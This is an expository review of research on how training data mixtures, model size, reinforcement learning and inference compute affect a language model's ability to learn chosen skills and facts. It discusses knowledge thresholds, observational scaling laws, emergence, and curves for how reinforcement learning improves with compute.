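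A 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens recalled almost none of the facts in 320,000 biographies when they made up a quarter of its training text. Its accuracy was 0.8%, compared with 0.4% for guessing. It recalled 7% of the facts when the biographies' share was 30%, 28% at 35%, and 58% at 45%. A model with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% at 40%.

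To test whether the models just needed more training, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long with a 20% share of biographies. It saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing. As the share fell, the training needed to reach 40% accuracy grew faster than a power law, and at a share of 25% it was more than twice what even an exponential fit predicted.

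They explain this by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack. The model has a limited capacity, *M*, measured as the amount of information it can store, and training fills it with whatever reduces the loss most per unit of space. Suppose the loss on web text is C + A · M^(−α), and biographies make up a share *r* of the mixture. One more unit of capacity for web text lowers the total loss by

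(1 − r) · α · A / M^(α+1)

while one more unit for biographies lowers it by r · p, where *p* is how often a given fact comes up within the biographies. The gain from web text shrinks as the model stores more of it, but the gain from biographies stays the same until the model knows them all. The best use of capacity is therefore web text alone until the two gains are equal, which happens when

r / (1 − r) = α · A / (p · M^(α+1))

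Below this share, a model of capacity *M* should store no biographies at all. For small shares, the threshold falls as M^(−(α+1)).

Gu and colleagues checked the exponent by training models on 10,000 biographies that appeared with widely varying frequencies. The lowest frequency at which a model reliably learned a biography was inversely proportional to model size to the power 1.15. They had predicted an exponent of 1.28 from the loss on web text, so the agreement is fairly good for such a simple argument. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger could learn facts that are about 14 times rarer, compared with 19 times rarer under the prediction.

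The thresholds also appear when models learn procedures rather than facts. When the researchers mixed examples of a simple calculation, the slope of a line between two points, into a collection of mathematical web pages, models again went abruptly from failing to succeeding as the examples' share of the data or the model size grew. The same happened when the task was to find the largest of 30 numbers, which has far too many possible inputs to memorise.

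The evidence is weaker for large models. The theory concerns models trained long enough to use their capacity well, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on only 2 billion tokens and the 6.9-billion-parameter model on only 1 billion. Most of the experiments also used a single random seed, although three seeds for the 70-million-parameter model gave closely matching results.

If the measured exponent held over a much wider range, a model 1,000 times larger than the 70-million-parameter one could learn the same biographies when they made up only 0.01% to 0.02% of its training data, compared with about 30% for the smaller model. Concentrating data on any particular body of knowledge would then matter less as models grew, and would help only with rarer material. This is a long extrapolation, but it is at least consistent with Meta's annealing results.

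These thresholds also make small-scale tests of data mixtures risky. A developer who tried a 25% share on the 70-million-parameter model would conclude that the biographies were useless, though a larger model would learn them easily. Real domains, however, contain many kinds of material with different thresholds, and Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to blur together. A smooth mixing law can then be accurate for code as a whole but fail to predict the point at which a model learns a particular technique.

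### What the other skills lose

Gu and colleagues also measured how much performance the model lost on other tasks, which is unusual in this literature. They trained 410-million-parameter models on different numbers of biographies and compared them with a model that saw none. The table gives recall as a percentage of all 1.28 million biographies, so a model that saw a quarter of them could reach at most about 25%. The benchmark column averages five general tests of language understanding, common sense and science.

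| Biographies in the training text | Share of the mixture | Recall | Rise in loss on web text | Fall in benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 20% | 0.4% | 0.001 | 0.6 points |
| 1,280,000 | 30% | 0.5% | 0.054 | 2.1 points |
| 320,000 | 20% | 23.5% | 0.019 | 0.9 points |
| 720,000 | 20% | 39.8% | 0.020 | 1.1 points |
| 800,000 | 20% | 1.2% | 0.021 | 1.3 points |

Removing nearly half of the biographies raised recall from almost zero to 40%, because each remaining person then appeared often enough to pass the threshold. A set of 800,000 biographies was too large for the same reason.

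This is a reason for developers to concentrate on fewer things, because spreading a fixed share of the data over too many valuable things can teach the model none of them. But a model can't learn from discarded material, so Gu and colleagues also tried restating facts in a compact form, which lets each one appear more often in the same number of tokens. On real Wikipedia biographies, adding such restatements equal to 10% of the original text quadrupled the number of facts a model learned, and adding 30% raised it about twentyfold.

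The losses look modest next to the gain. The model reached about 40% recall and scored one point lower on the benchmarks, and some of the smaller differences could be noise. But the figures don't show a simple exchange of one kind of knowledge for another. With 800,000 biographies, web loss rose just as much, yet the model learned almost nothing. With a 30% share of the complete set, web loss rose more than twice as much and the model learned nothing. If limited capacity were the only cause, a model that stored no biographies should have lost little on web text. Some of the damage may come from the repeated text itself, or from biographies that the model had partly learned.

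Concentrating resources can therefore be worthwhile, but it brings only losses if the developer stops just short of the threshold. The benchmarks cover only a few general abilities, so their average would not have shown whether learning the biographies displaced a rare skill.

### When growth is smooth

In *A Resource Model For Neural Scaling Law*, Song, Liu and colleagues found no thresholds in how subtasks compete for neurons. They trained small networks on simple problems and counted the neurons each subtask used. The loss on a subtask was inversely proportional to its number of neurons. When the whole network grew, every subtask gained neurons in the same proportion, so if one subtask had twice as many neurons as another in a small network, it still had twice as many in a large one.

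This is compatible with a network that ignores rare tasks. In the theorem about utility, suppose the variances are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Once a task has several features, their number is proportional to the square root of the task's frequency, whatever the network's width, and the variance not yet captured is about one divided by that number. Song and colleagues observed both regularities. Thresholds matter for the first feature or two, and after that growth is smooth.

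If a skill is below the threshold, a small increase in its data can take a model from lacking the skill to being competent at it. If the model already has the skill, quadrupling its data only doubles its units and halves its remaining error, at least while its share of the total is small. The largest current models probably have at least some competence in most abilities that developers care about, including coding. More data for those abilities should therefore bring steady, diminishing returns, with jumps only in rare techniques and facts within them.

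Song and colleagues also derive a scaling exponent from their model. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, so a loss inversely proportional to width falls with the number of parameters with an exponent of 1/3, close to Chinchilla's 0.34. With a fixed number of layers, the same argument gives 1/2. I wouldn't put much weight on the match, because the four largest OLMo models all have 16 layers, and Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's shape hardly affects the loss.

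### Taking turns, and splitting a model into parts

Skills can also compete for training time. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two independent tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, and its progress sped up just as the network finished learning the common task. The researchers call this the Domino effect.

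Their resource model describes it with one equation. If u_i is the fraction of skill *i* that the network has yet to learn, and p_i is the skill's frequency, then

du_i/dt = −η · p_i · u_i / (Σ p_j · u_j + N₀)

Here η sets the overall speed, and N₀ is effort that helps no skill. Each skill's share of the training effort depends on how common it is and how much of it is left to learn. For two skills with frequencies of 90% and 10%, and N₀ = 0, the common skill starts with 90% of the effort. By the time the network has learned 99% of the common skill, it has learned about 40% of the rare one, which then receives 87% of the effort.

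When the frequencies are very far apart, this reduces to the Domino model, in which a network learns skills one at a time and *n* skills take *n* times as long as one. A skill's frequency then matters only because it determines the order of learning, so doubling the data for a skill has no effect unless that moves it ahead of another. If the network has enough capacity, concentrating data on a skill affects only how soon the network learns it, because the network eventually learns every skill if it trains long enough.

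Liu and colleagues show that the order in which a network learns skills can also depend on whether one skill builds on others. They trained a network on two easy logic puzzles and a harder one that combined them, showing all three equally often. The network solved the harder puzzle soon after the easy ones. When they replaced the harder puzzle with an equally hard one that shared nothing with the easy ones, the network took far longer to solve it. A developer who cuts easy material to make room for hard material could therefore slow the learning of the hard skill they care about.

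They also tried giving rare skills more of the training effort in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They couldn't identify the skills, so they gave more weight to tokens with high loss. Doing this for the first 2,000 of 10,000 steps helped slightly, lowering the loss by an amount on the order of 0.01, but continuing for longer helped less or did harm. Their explanation is that many tokens have high loss because they are noise. A model's errors are therefore a poor guide to which rare skills are worth learning.

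They find that modularity, or dividing a network into separate parts, can cut the time to learn *n* skills from proportional to *n* to proportional to √n. This follows from their formulas, in which the speed of learning grows as the square root of the number of parameters. If each of *n* skills has its own part, with 1/n of the parameters, each part learns √n times more slowly, but all of them learn at once. A hundred skills then take ten times as long as one skill in the undivided network, instead of a hundred times as long.

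Dividing the network is close to the opposite of concentrating resources. The most common skill, which an undivided network learns first, takes ten times as long to learn, and the skills that were learned last benefit the most. A developer who wanted one chosen skill quickly would do better to make it the first skill an undivided network learns. The calculation also assumes that the skills are independent and that someone knows how to assign them to parts.

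Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many small, separate networks, called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to a few of them. This lets the model store much more than it uses for any one token. Training sets the router's choices along with everything else, so developers don't reserve a share of the experts for a subject such as mathematics. The training loss usually includes a term that encourages an even spread of tokens among the experts. If the extra experts add usable capacity, they lower the threshold for every rare skill, as a larger ordinary model would, and so reduce the need to concentrate the data.

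In these experiments, the researchers changed how often a task appeared, how evenly its examples were spread, how compactly the text stated it or how large the whole network was, and training divided the parameters among skills accordingly. They never assigned parameters to a skill directly, so developers can use these methods to steer capacity only indirectly. With a rare skill, they may see no effect until they have changed the data enough.

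## Evidence from released models on how skills improve together

Developers have released hundreds of language models with benchmark scores, so researchers can study skills in models far larger than they could afford to train. If skills rise together across these models, developers may find it hard to improve one alone. But developers didn't choose their training text at random, so the pattern could also come from them making similar choices.

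### Reducing many benchmarks to a few skills

In an observational scaling study, researchers collect the scores of many released models, reduce them to a few underlying or "latent" skills, and relate those skills to model size, training tokens or compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the approach as a way to study scaling without training any models. It used 77 base models, which had not yet been tuned to follow instructions, from 21 families. Models in a family share a recipe and differ mainly in size.

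They applied principal component analysis to the models' scores on eight benchmarks. This method replaces correlated scores with a few weighted combinations, the first of which captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mostly reflected programming.

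Within a family, each component *k* rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S_k = θ_k · log C + ν_k

Each family has its own slope, θ_k, and starting level, ν_k, for each component. A family can therefore be good at programming for its compute and mediocre at everything else. Ruan and colleagues describe these as differences in efficiency, but the differences must partly reflect the training text, since the sample includes StarCoder and CodeLlama, which were trained specifically on code.

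Separate skills could produce an 80% component if they all improve with compute, so the component isn't strong evidence that skills can't be separated. For example, if eight skills have nothing else in common, and differences in compute account for 80% of the variance in each score, then any two scores have a correlation of 0.8. The first component explains (1 + 7 × 0.8)/8, or 82.5%, of the total variance, yet the correlation is zero among models with equal compute. Three components would explain only 87.5% in this example, so the measured 97% suggests some further overlap, perhaps because several of the benchmarks test common sense in similar ways.

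The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. If all eight count equally, each contributes 12.5% of the variance, so a component that explains 80% could entirely miss HumanEval, the only one that tests programming. Any index that reduces a model to one number can hide differences in particular skills. A model that scores 80 on coding and 40 on factual questions has the same average as one with the scores reversed, but a developer who wants a coding assistant would prefer the first.

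### Four skills and their preferred model sizes

Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, but real skills can be correlated. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) instead tied each latent skill to an "anchor" benchmark that they assumed measures only that skill. They used 285 models from 170 families and 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Four skills fitted the data well: mathematics, instruction following, common sense, and logical and linguistic reasoning.

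For a model with *s* billion parameters and *t* trillion training tokens, the level of skill *k* is

θ_k = α_k + β_k0 · ln s + β_k1 · ln t + β_k2 · ln s · ln t

Here α_k is the family's own level, and the β terms are the same for every family. A weighted sum of the four skills predicts each benchmark score through an S-shaped curve whose lowest value is the score from guessing.

Mathematics rose faster with tokens (0.77) than with size (0.43), while common sense rose faster with size (0.84) than with tokens (0.38). Logical reasoning also seemed to rise faster with size (0.66) than with tokens (0.45), but the standard errors of 0.11 and 0.15 are too large to be confident of that. Cai and colleagues then calculated the best split between parameters and tokens for each skill at ten compute budgets. The table shows four of these budgets, with parameters in billions followed by tokens in trillions.

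| Training compute (FLOP) | Mathematics | Instruction following | Common sense, and logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 × 10^21 | 0.07 / 9.5 | 0.53 / 1.3 | 4.5 / 0.15 |
| 6.4 × 10^22 | 0.71 / 15 | 2.1 / 5.1 | 71 / 0.15 |
| 1.0 × 10^24 | 11 / 15 | 11 / 15 | 180 / 0.94 |
| 1.6 × 10^25 | 180 / 15 | 180 / 15 | 180 / 15 |

At 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP, the best model for common sense is 100 times larger than the best one for mathematics. But most of these figures are limits that Cai and colleagues set to keep the calculation within the range of their data, including caps of 180 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. At the largest budget, which is still about 31 times smaller than frontier training compute, both caps apply, so all four skills have the same optimum.

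The formula's optimum moves towards the limits because the formula has almost no diminishing returns. At fixed compute, ln s + ln t is constant. If the interaction term β_k2 is zero, each step from parameters towards tokens changes the skill by the same amount, so the optimum is as far as possible in one direction. For mathematics, the term is only 0.026, with a standard error of 0.024. In the Chinchilla formula, each penalty shrinks as its resource grows, which produces an optimum in between. Without the limits, the formula's optimum for the second budget in the table would be an impractical allocation of about 4.5 million parameters and 2,300 trillion tokens.

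Instruction following is the only skill with optima inside the limits, at about 2,400 tokens per parameter. Developers mostly teach this skill after pretraining, as Cai and colleagues point out, so the number of pretraining tokens is a poor guide to it.

The direction of the results for mathematics and common sense is more believable than their size. It broadly agrees with the controlled experiments by Roberts and colleagues, in which knowledge benefited more from larger models and code benefited more from additional tokens. But if reasoning in general benefits from more tokens, logical reasoning shouldn't be grouped with common sense.

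A larger problem is that the statistical model leaves out the data mixture. It assumes that a family's level is unrelated to its models' sizes and token counts. Developers often train every size in a family on a similar number of tokens, so much of the evidence on tokens comes from comparing families. Families with more tokens are often newer and may have more mathematics in their text. Suppose the true slope for tokens is only 0.3, and families with four times as many tokens also have a data mixture that raises their mathematics level by 0.66. The estimated slope would be 0.77, as observed. But the true slope would be below the 0.43 for size, so the best model for mathematics would be a large one trained on few tokens.

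Cai and colleagues' results are still consistent with large gains from concentration. Cai and colleagues measure each skill in standard deviations between model families, after adjusting for model size and training tokens. At one billion parameters, a family one standard deviation better at mathematics has the same advantage as one trained on 3.6 times as many tokens. Some of that advantage could come from concentrating on mathematics, but it could also come from better architecture, cleaner text or fine-tuning.

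The families' own levels also correlate across skills. Logical reasoning has a correlation of more than 0.5 with both mathematics and common sense. These correlations are better evidence of a link between skills than the 80% component, because they don't come from size or tokens alone. But at a correlation of 0.5, one skill explains only a quarter of the variance in the other.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

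These studies start from benchmark scores, whereas scaling laws usually predict loss. In 2022 it seemed that predicting scores from loss might be impossible in principle. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models.

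Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) recount in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that the jumps in the GPT models' arithmetic disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues scored answers by the number of wrong tokens instead of by whether the whole answer was right. They also created jumps in image models by changing the metric.

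Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model must get all of them right, and its errors are independent. If it gets each token right 50% of the time, it gets 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, of the answers right. At 90% per token, it gets 35% right, and at 99%, it gets 90% right. While per-token accuracy is low, a long period of steady improvement would hardly show up in the score.

This is a point in favour of concentration, because a small reduction in loss on a chosen skill can turn a tool that usually fails into one that usually works. The same arithmetic applies to the skills that lose resources. If accuracy per token on another task drops from 99% to 98%, the share of correct answers falls from 90% to 82% for ten-token answers and from 37% to 13% for 100-token answers.

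The choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers, no matter how researchers score it. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that smoother metrics remove some jumps but not others, such as training runs that split into successes and failures depending on the random seed. The thresholds that Gu and colleagues found for biographies are another example. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that the general claim of emergence is untestable because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

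### Predicting task scores from loss or compute

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues to test how often predictions of task performance succeed. On 18 tasks (39%), performance improved smoothly along a simple curve as loss fell. On the other 28, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, was very noisy or showed no trend.

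Larger models may also do better on tasks outside the 39%. For example, a task with a sudden improvement may follow an S-shaped curve, which a different formula could fit. The range of models also matters. Scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of models because their losses were too similar, but a trend appeared across a wider range of models.

Lourie and colleagues also found that changing the text used to measure loss could reverse a comparison between training datasets. When they measured loss on the web text C4, models trained on another collection, RedPajama, seemed to improve sooner at CoQA, a test of conversational questions, than models trained on C4, but the order reversed when they measured loss on programming languages. The reason may be that C4 contains little code. If so, a model trained on it has to be fairly good in general before it predicts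 code as well as a model that has seen more code, so it looks better at conversation when the two have equal loss on code. A developer who concentrates on code and then compares models at equal code loss could be misled in the same way.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They skipped the loss and predicted accuracy, *Q*, directly from compute:

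−ln Q = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted *Q* so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was about 2 percentage points. Predicting the loss first, then converting it to accuracy, gave errors about three times as large because errors in the first step carried over to the second.

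The formula fits well with the metric argument. In the ten-token example, −ln Q is ten times the loss per token, so if that loss falls as a power law towards zero, −ln Q does too. Krajewski and colleagues don't claim to know why their formula works, and real answers are more complicated than the ones in this example. They also left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, where a sudden improvement would be hardest to predict.

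The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Krajewski and colleagues chose 12 popular benchmarks and kept the recipe and data mixture fixed, whereas Gadre and colleagues' 46 tasks included many less familiar ones. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports that some tasks improve with scale while others plateau or get worse. Its neural network predicts a model's accuracy from the model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens, with an average error of 1.99% on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that converting losses into benchmark scores accurately required more than 200 validation sets.

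Benchmark scores are only a stand-in for usefulness. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that scaling laws "predict technical metrics – not end-user value". They give the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws. One discontinued product is weak evidence, since OpenAI may have dropped it more for its running costs than for its abilities. But Bengio and colleagues also note that a model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software, and that researchers can't reliably predict when particular capabilities will emerge.

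### Training text as a common cause

The most useful evidence on why skills improve together comes from experiments that change one thing at a time. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved copies of models at different points in training, and plotted each one's loss on test questions against its loss on general text. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, usually moved it only a little, and changing the architecture, size or optimiser settings hardly moved it.

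Two models with the same training text and the same general loss should therefore have similar skills, even if one is a transformer and the other isn't. Skills would then seem to improve together across any group of models trained on similar text, although a developer could still improve them separately by changing the text. The finding is less certain for coding and mathematical problem-solving, the skills that advocates of concentration care about most, because none of the nine tests was dedicated to them. The tests covered common sense, science and general knowledge.

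Krajewski and colleagues trained their main models on a mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. When they trained a second set on C4 alone, accuracy on eight benchmarks still rose predictably with compute, but accuracy on coding and mathematics stayed at chance. So compute improved all of these skills together only when the training text covered all of them. Removing nearly all the code and mathematics is an extreme change, and we can infer little from it about the gain from raising code's share from 15% to 30%.

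In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on the link between loss and capability to compare model designs. They stress that the link holds only while the training data stays the same, and they expect research on data to need different methods. A developer who changes the data mixture to concentrate on chosen skills therefore can't use this link to predict the result.

Their experiments also suggest that tuning is another shared cause. To get an accurate scaling law from small models, they needed to try about 256 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each model size. With only four combinations, they saw no scaling law. A badly tuned model is likely to be worse at most things, so differences in tuning would make skills rise and fall together. This should matter less for large models, which are easier to tune.

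Developers' choices can bias the comparison in either direction. A well-funded developer may add good code, good mathematics text and more compute at once, so mathematics scores would rise with the share of code even if code didn't help with mathematics. A developer may also add mathematics text because its last model was weak at mathematics, which would make the extra text look less useful than it is. Release decisions can also create a false trade-off between skills. If developers publish only models with a high average score, a published model that is weak at coding must be strong at something else, even if the two skills are unrelated.

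Comparing two versions of the same model avoids some of these problems. Cai and colleagues compared the Yi-1.5 models with chat versions the developer had tuned for conversation and following instructions. The chat versions were clearly better at following instructions and differed little in the other three skills. This is some of the better evidence from released models that developers can improve one skill without much loss elsewhere. However, Cai and colleagues note that Maia Polo and colleagues earlier found that instruction-tuned models were worse at reasoning. Neither comparison shows what the developers could have achieved by spending the same resources on something else.

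## Reinforcement learning and inference compute aimed at chosen tasks

Reinforcement learning after pretraining is the clearest real example of concentrating resources on chosen capabilities, because the developer picks every problem, whereas pretraining text mixes thousands of subjects. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the program has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, developers mostly use mathematics problems with known answers and coding problems with tests.

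*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. (A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour.) The paper also reports that OpenAI used over ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, its previous reasoning model.

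Developers choose these tasks partly because they are easy to grade. For example, a program can check an integral much more easily than a research plan. The most heavily trained skills therefore aren't necessarily the most valuable.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance grows with reinforcement-learning compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

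R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

*R* is the share of answers that are correct, R₀ is its starting level, and *A* is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain. *B* measures efficiency, meaning how steeply the curve rises. In one comparison, the paper's preferred recipe had a *B* of about 2. At that value, a model has made 20% of its possible gain at half of C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid.

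The main test used a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems and scored on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. A curve fitted to the results up to 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645. When training continued to 100,000 GPU-hours, the scores levelled off near 0.65. A larger mixture-of-experts model also stayed close to its predicted curve when training was extended from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

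These forecasts are good, but they extrapolate to only two or three times the compute, on problems very similar to the training problems. In some runs with small batches, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving while the score on the held-out problems kept rising, so a smooth curve for the chosen task is weak evidence of wider improvement.

The ceiling matters most for concentrating resources because once a model is near it, more training of the same kind achieves almost nothing, however valuable the skill. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one recipe by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. The larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A developer who wants to get further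 in mathematics may therefore need a more capable model overall.

### Rival curves

Khatri and colleagues also tried a power law of the form A − D/C^B, where *D* is a constant. This curve also has a ceiling, and the S-curve approaches the same form at high compute. But when they fitted the power law to the main run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted that the model would eventually get every answer right. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the predicted ceiling to 0.74, still well above the actual 0.65.

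Other researchers use curves with no ceiling below a perfect score. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They found that the share of wrong answers, *L*, fell as a power law:

log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N)

where k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N) and E(N) is a constant for each model size. Larger models learn more efficiently, but the advantage levels off as k(N) approaches K_max. *L* itself has no floor above zero, so the formula implies that enough training would remove every error.

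In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on chess games and puzzles. They used a third form, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to the score. They argued that researchers can't reliably identify the ceiling of an S-curve unless training has nearly reached it. Their straight line approximates the middle of the S-curve, but would eventually predict scores above 100%.

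The choice of curve makes little difference within the measured range but a very large difference beyond it. The table shows an invented example in which all three curves have the same values at 0.5 and 2 units of compute. The S-curve has a starting level of 30%, a ceiling of 65% and a *B* of 1.

| Compute | S-curve | Power law in the error | Straight line in log compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
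| 10 | 61.8% | 64.0% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 64.7% | 75.1% | 86.3% |
| 1,000 | 65.0% | 82.8% | 105.6% |

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the S-curve and the straight line were often nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range. The researchers then extended two training runs to almost twice the fitted compute. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable than those for mathematics. These results don't establish a single law or justify relying on any of these curves far beyond the measured range.

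### Whether mathematics training helps elsewhere

Cheng and colleagues also tested how training affects other skills. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems, and trained a second copy of Qwen on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Each run lasted 200 steps. The table shows percentage scores on selected benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen, maths | Qwen, maths and code | Gemma before | Gemma, maths |
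|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| CodeContests (code) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (use of software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

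The version of Qwen trained only on mathematics improved on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and got worse on six. Gemma, trained on the same problems, improved on four and got worse on ten. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on planning and tool use.

Some of the changes may have little to do with skill. Qwen's score on CoQA, the test of conversational questions, rose from 11.8% to 53.6%. Unlike Gemma, Qwen started as a base model with no tuning for conversation, so it may mostly have learned to give answers in the expected form.

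Qwen scored 13 points higher on AIME 2024 after training on mathematics and code than after training on mathematics alone, although both runs had the same number of steps and problems per step. The broader allocation therefore did better even on the skill that the narrower one targeted. This is only one pair of runs, and AIME 2024 has just 30 questions, so part of the difference could be luck.

Cheng and colleagues compared the mathematics-trained Qwen's solutions with the original model's on 240 questions. The number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at that question. They explain transfer as a change in which strategies the model tends to use. The model improves on another task if training favours a strategy that also works there, and gets worse if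 training suppresses one that the task needs.

Tan and colleagues found less transfer. Their models improved on mathematics benchmarks from outside the training set, but only slightly on code and science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. Both studies suggest that developers can target improvements in mathematics fairly precisely, but that these improvements may not extend to reasoning in general.

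Reinforcement learning has the advantage of needing less distinct material than targeted pretraining. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and reused a smaller set of problems up to 25 times with no significant loss in performance. When they reused the problems 100 times, the models overfitted.

### Ord's case for inference compute

In October 2025, Toby Ord argued that most of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from models learning to make good use of longer reasoning. In his reading of early results, training improved answers somewhat at a fixed length, but it improved them considerably more by letting the models use about 30 times as many tokens productively.

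Ord then compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while multiplying reinforcement-learning compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He found a similar slope in a later chart for o3.

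Early increases in reinforcement learning were nevertheless worthwhile because it started from such a small share of training compute. If a developer uses 1% as much compute for it as for pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. If the developer uses equal amounts for both, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord concluded that developers had nearly exhausted the gains they could get from this kind of training without greatly increasing total compute, and that further progress would depend more on inference. Relying on inference adds a recurring cost, since the developer pays for longer reasoning each time someone uses the model.

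Khatri and colleagues' results support part of this argument, because letting the model write longer answers raised its ceiling. But their curve doesn't fit Ord's 10,000-fold figure. With a *B* of 2, a model needs only four times the compute to go from 20% to 80% of its possible gain. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Ord's comes from the scores of OpenAI's models and the other measures progress towards a ceiling within one run. Still, the slope depends on the recipe and on how far training has progressed. A developer who has reached the ceiling also gains almost nothing from more compute with the same recipe, whereas a gentle slope would still bring some improvement.

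Chess experiments by Shen and colleagues bear on Ord's forecast, although their paper doesn't address him. They measured how best to divide a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. So reinforcement learning can remain worthwhile when it takes more than a trivial share of the budget, at least in chess and for the model's first answer.

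Reinforcement learning can also save inference compute. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the original Qwen model tested by Cheng and colleagues solved 86% of problems in at least one of four attempts. After mathematics training, it solved 87% in a single attempt. On AIME 2024, the corresponding figures were 32% and 33%. One attempt after training was therefore about as successful as four before it, and there was no need to pick the right answer from several. The saving in compute would be smaller if the trained model wrote longer answers.

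If Ord is right, developers can still concentrate resources, but they will do more of it when people use the model. A company could reserve long reasoning for mathematics and code and give short answers to everything else.

### Directing attempts at hard questions

A developer can also concentrate inference compute on particular questions. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt. The probability that at least one of *k* attempts is right is

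1 − (1 − p)^k

and one more attempt raises it by p(1 − p)^k. An easy question soon has little left to gain.

For example, suppose that *p* is 0.8 for one question and 0.1 for another, and that the developer has enough compute for ten attempts. With five attempts each, the chance of at least one right answer is nearly 100% for the easy question and 41% for the hard one. With two attempts at the easy question and eight at the hard one, the chances are 96% and 57%. The compute should therefore go to fairly hard questions, but a nearly impossible one with a *p* of 0.001 should get no attempts, because the first would add only a tenth of a percentage point.

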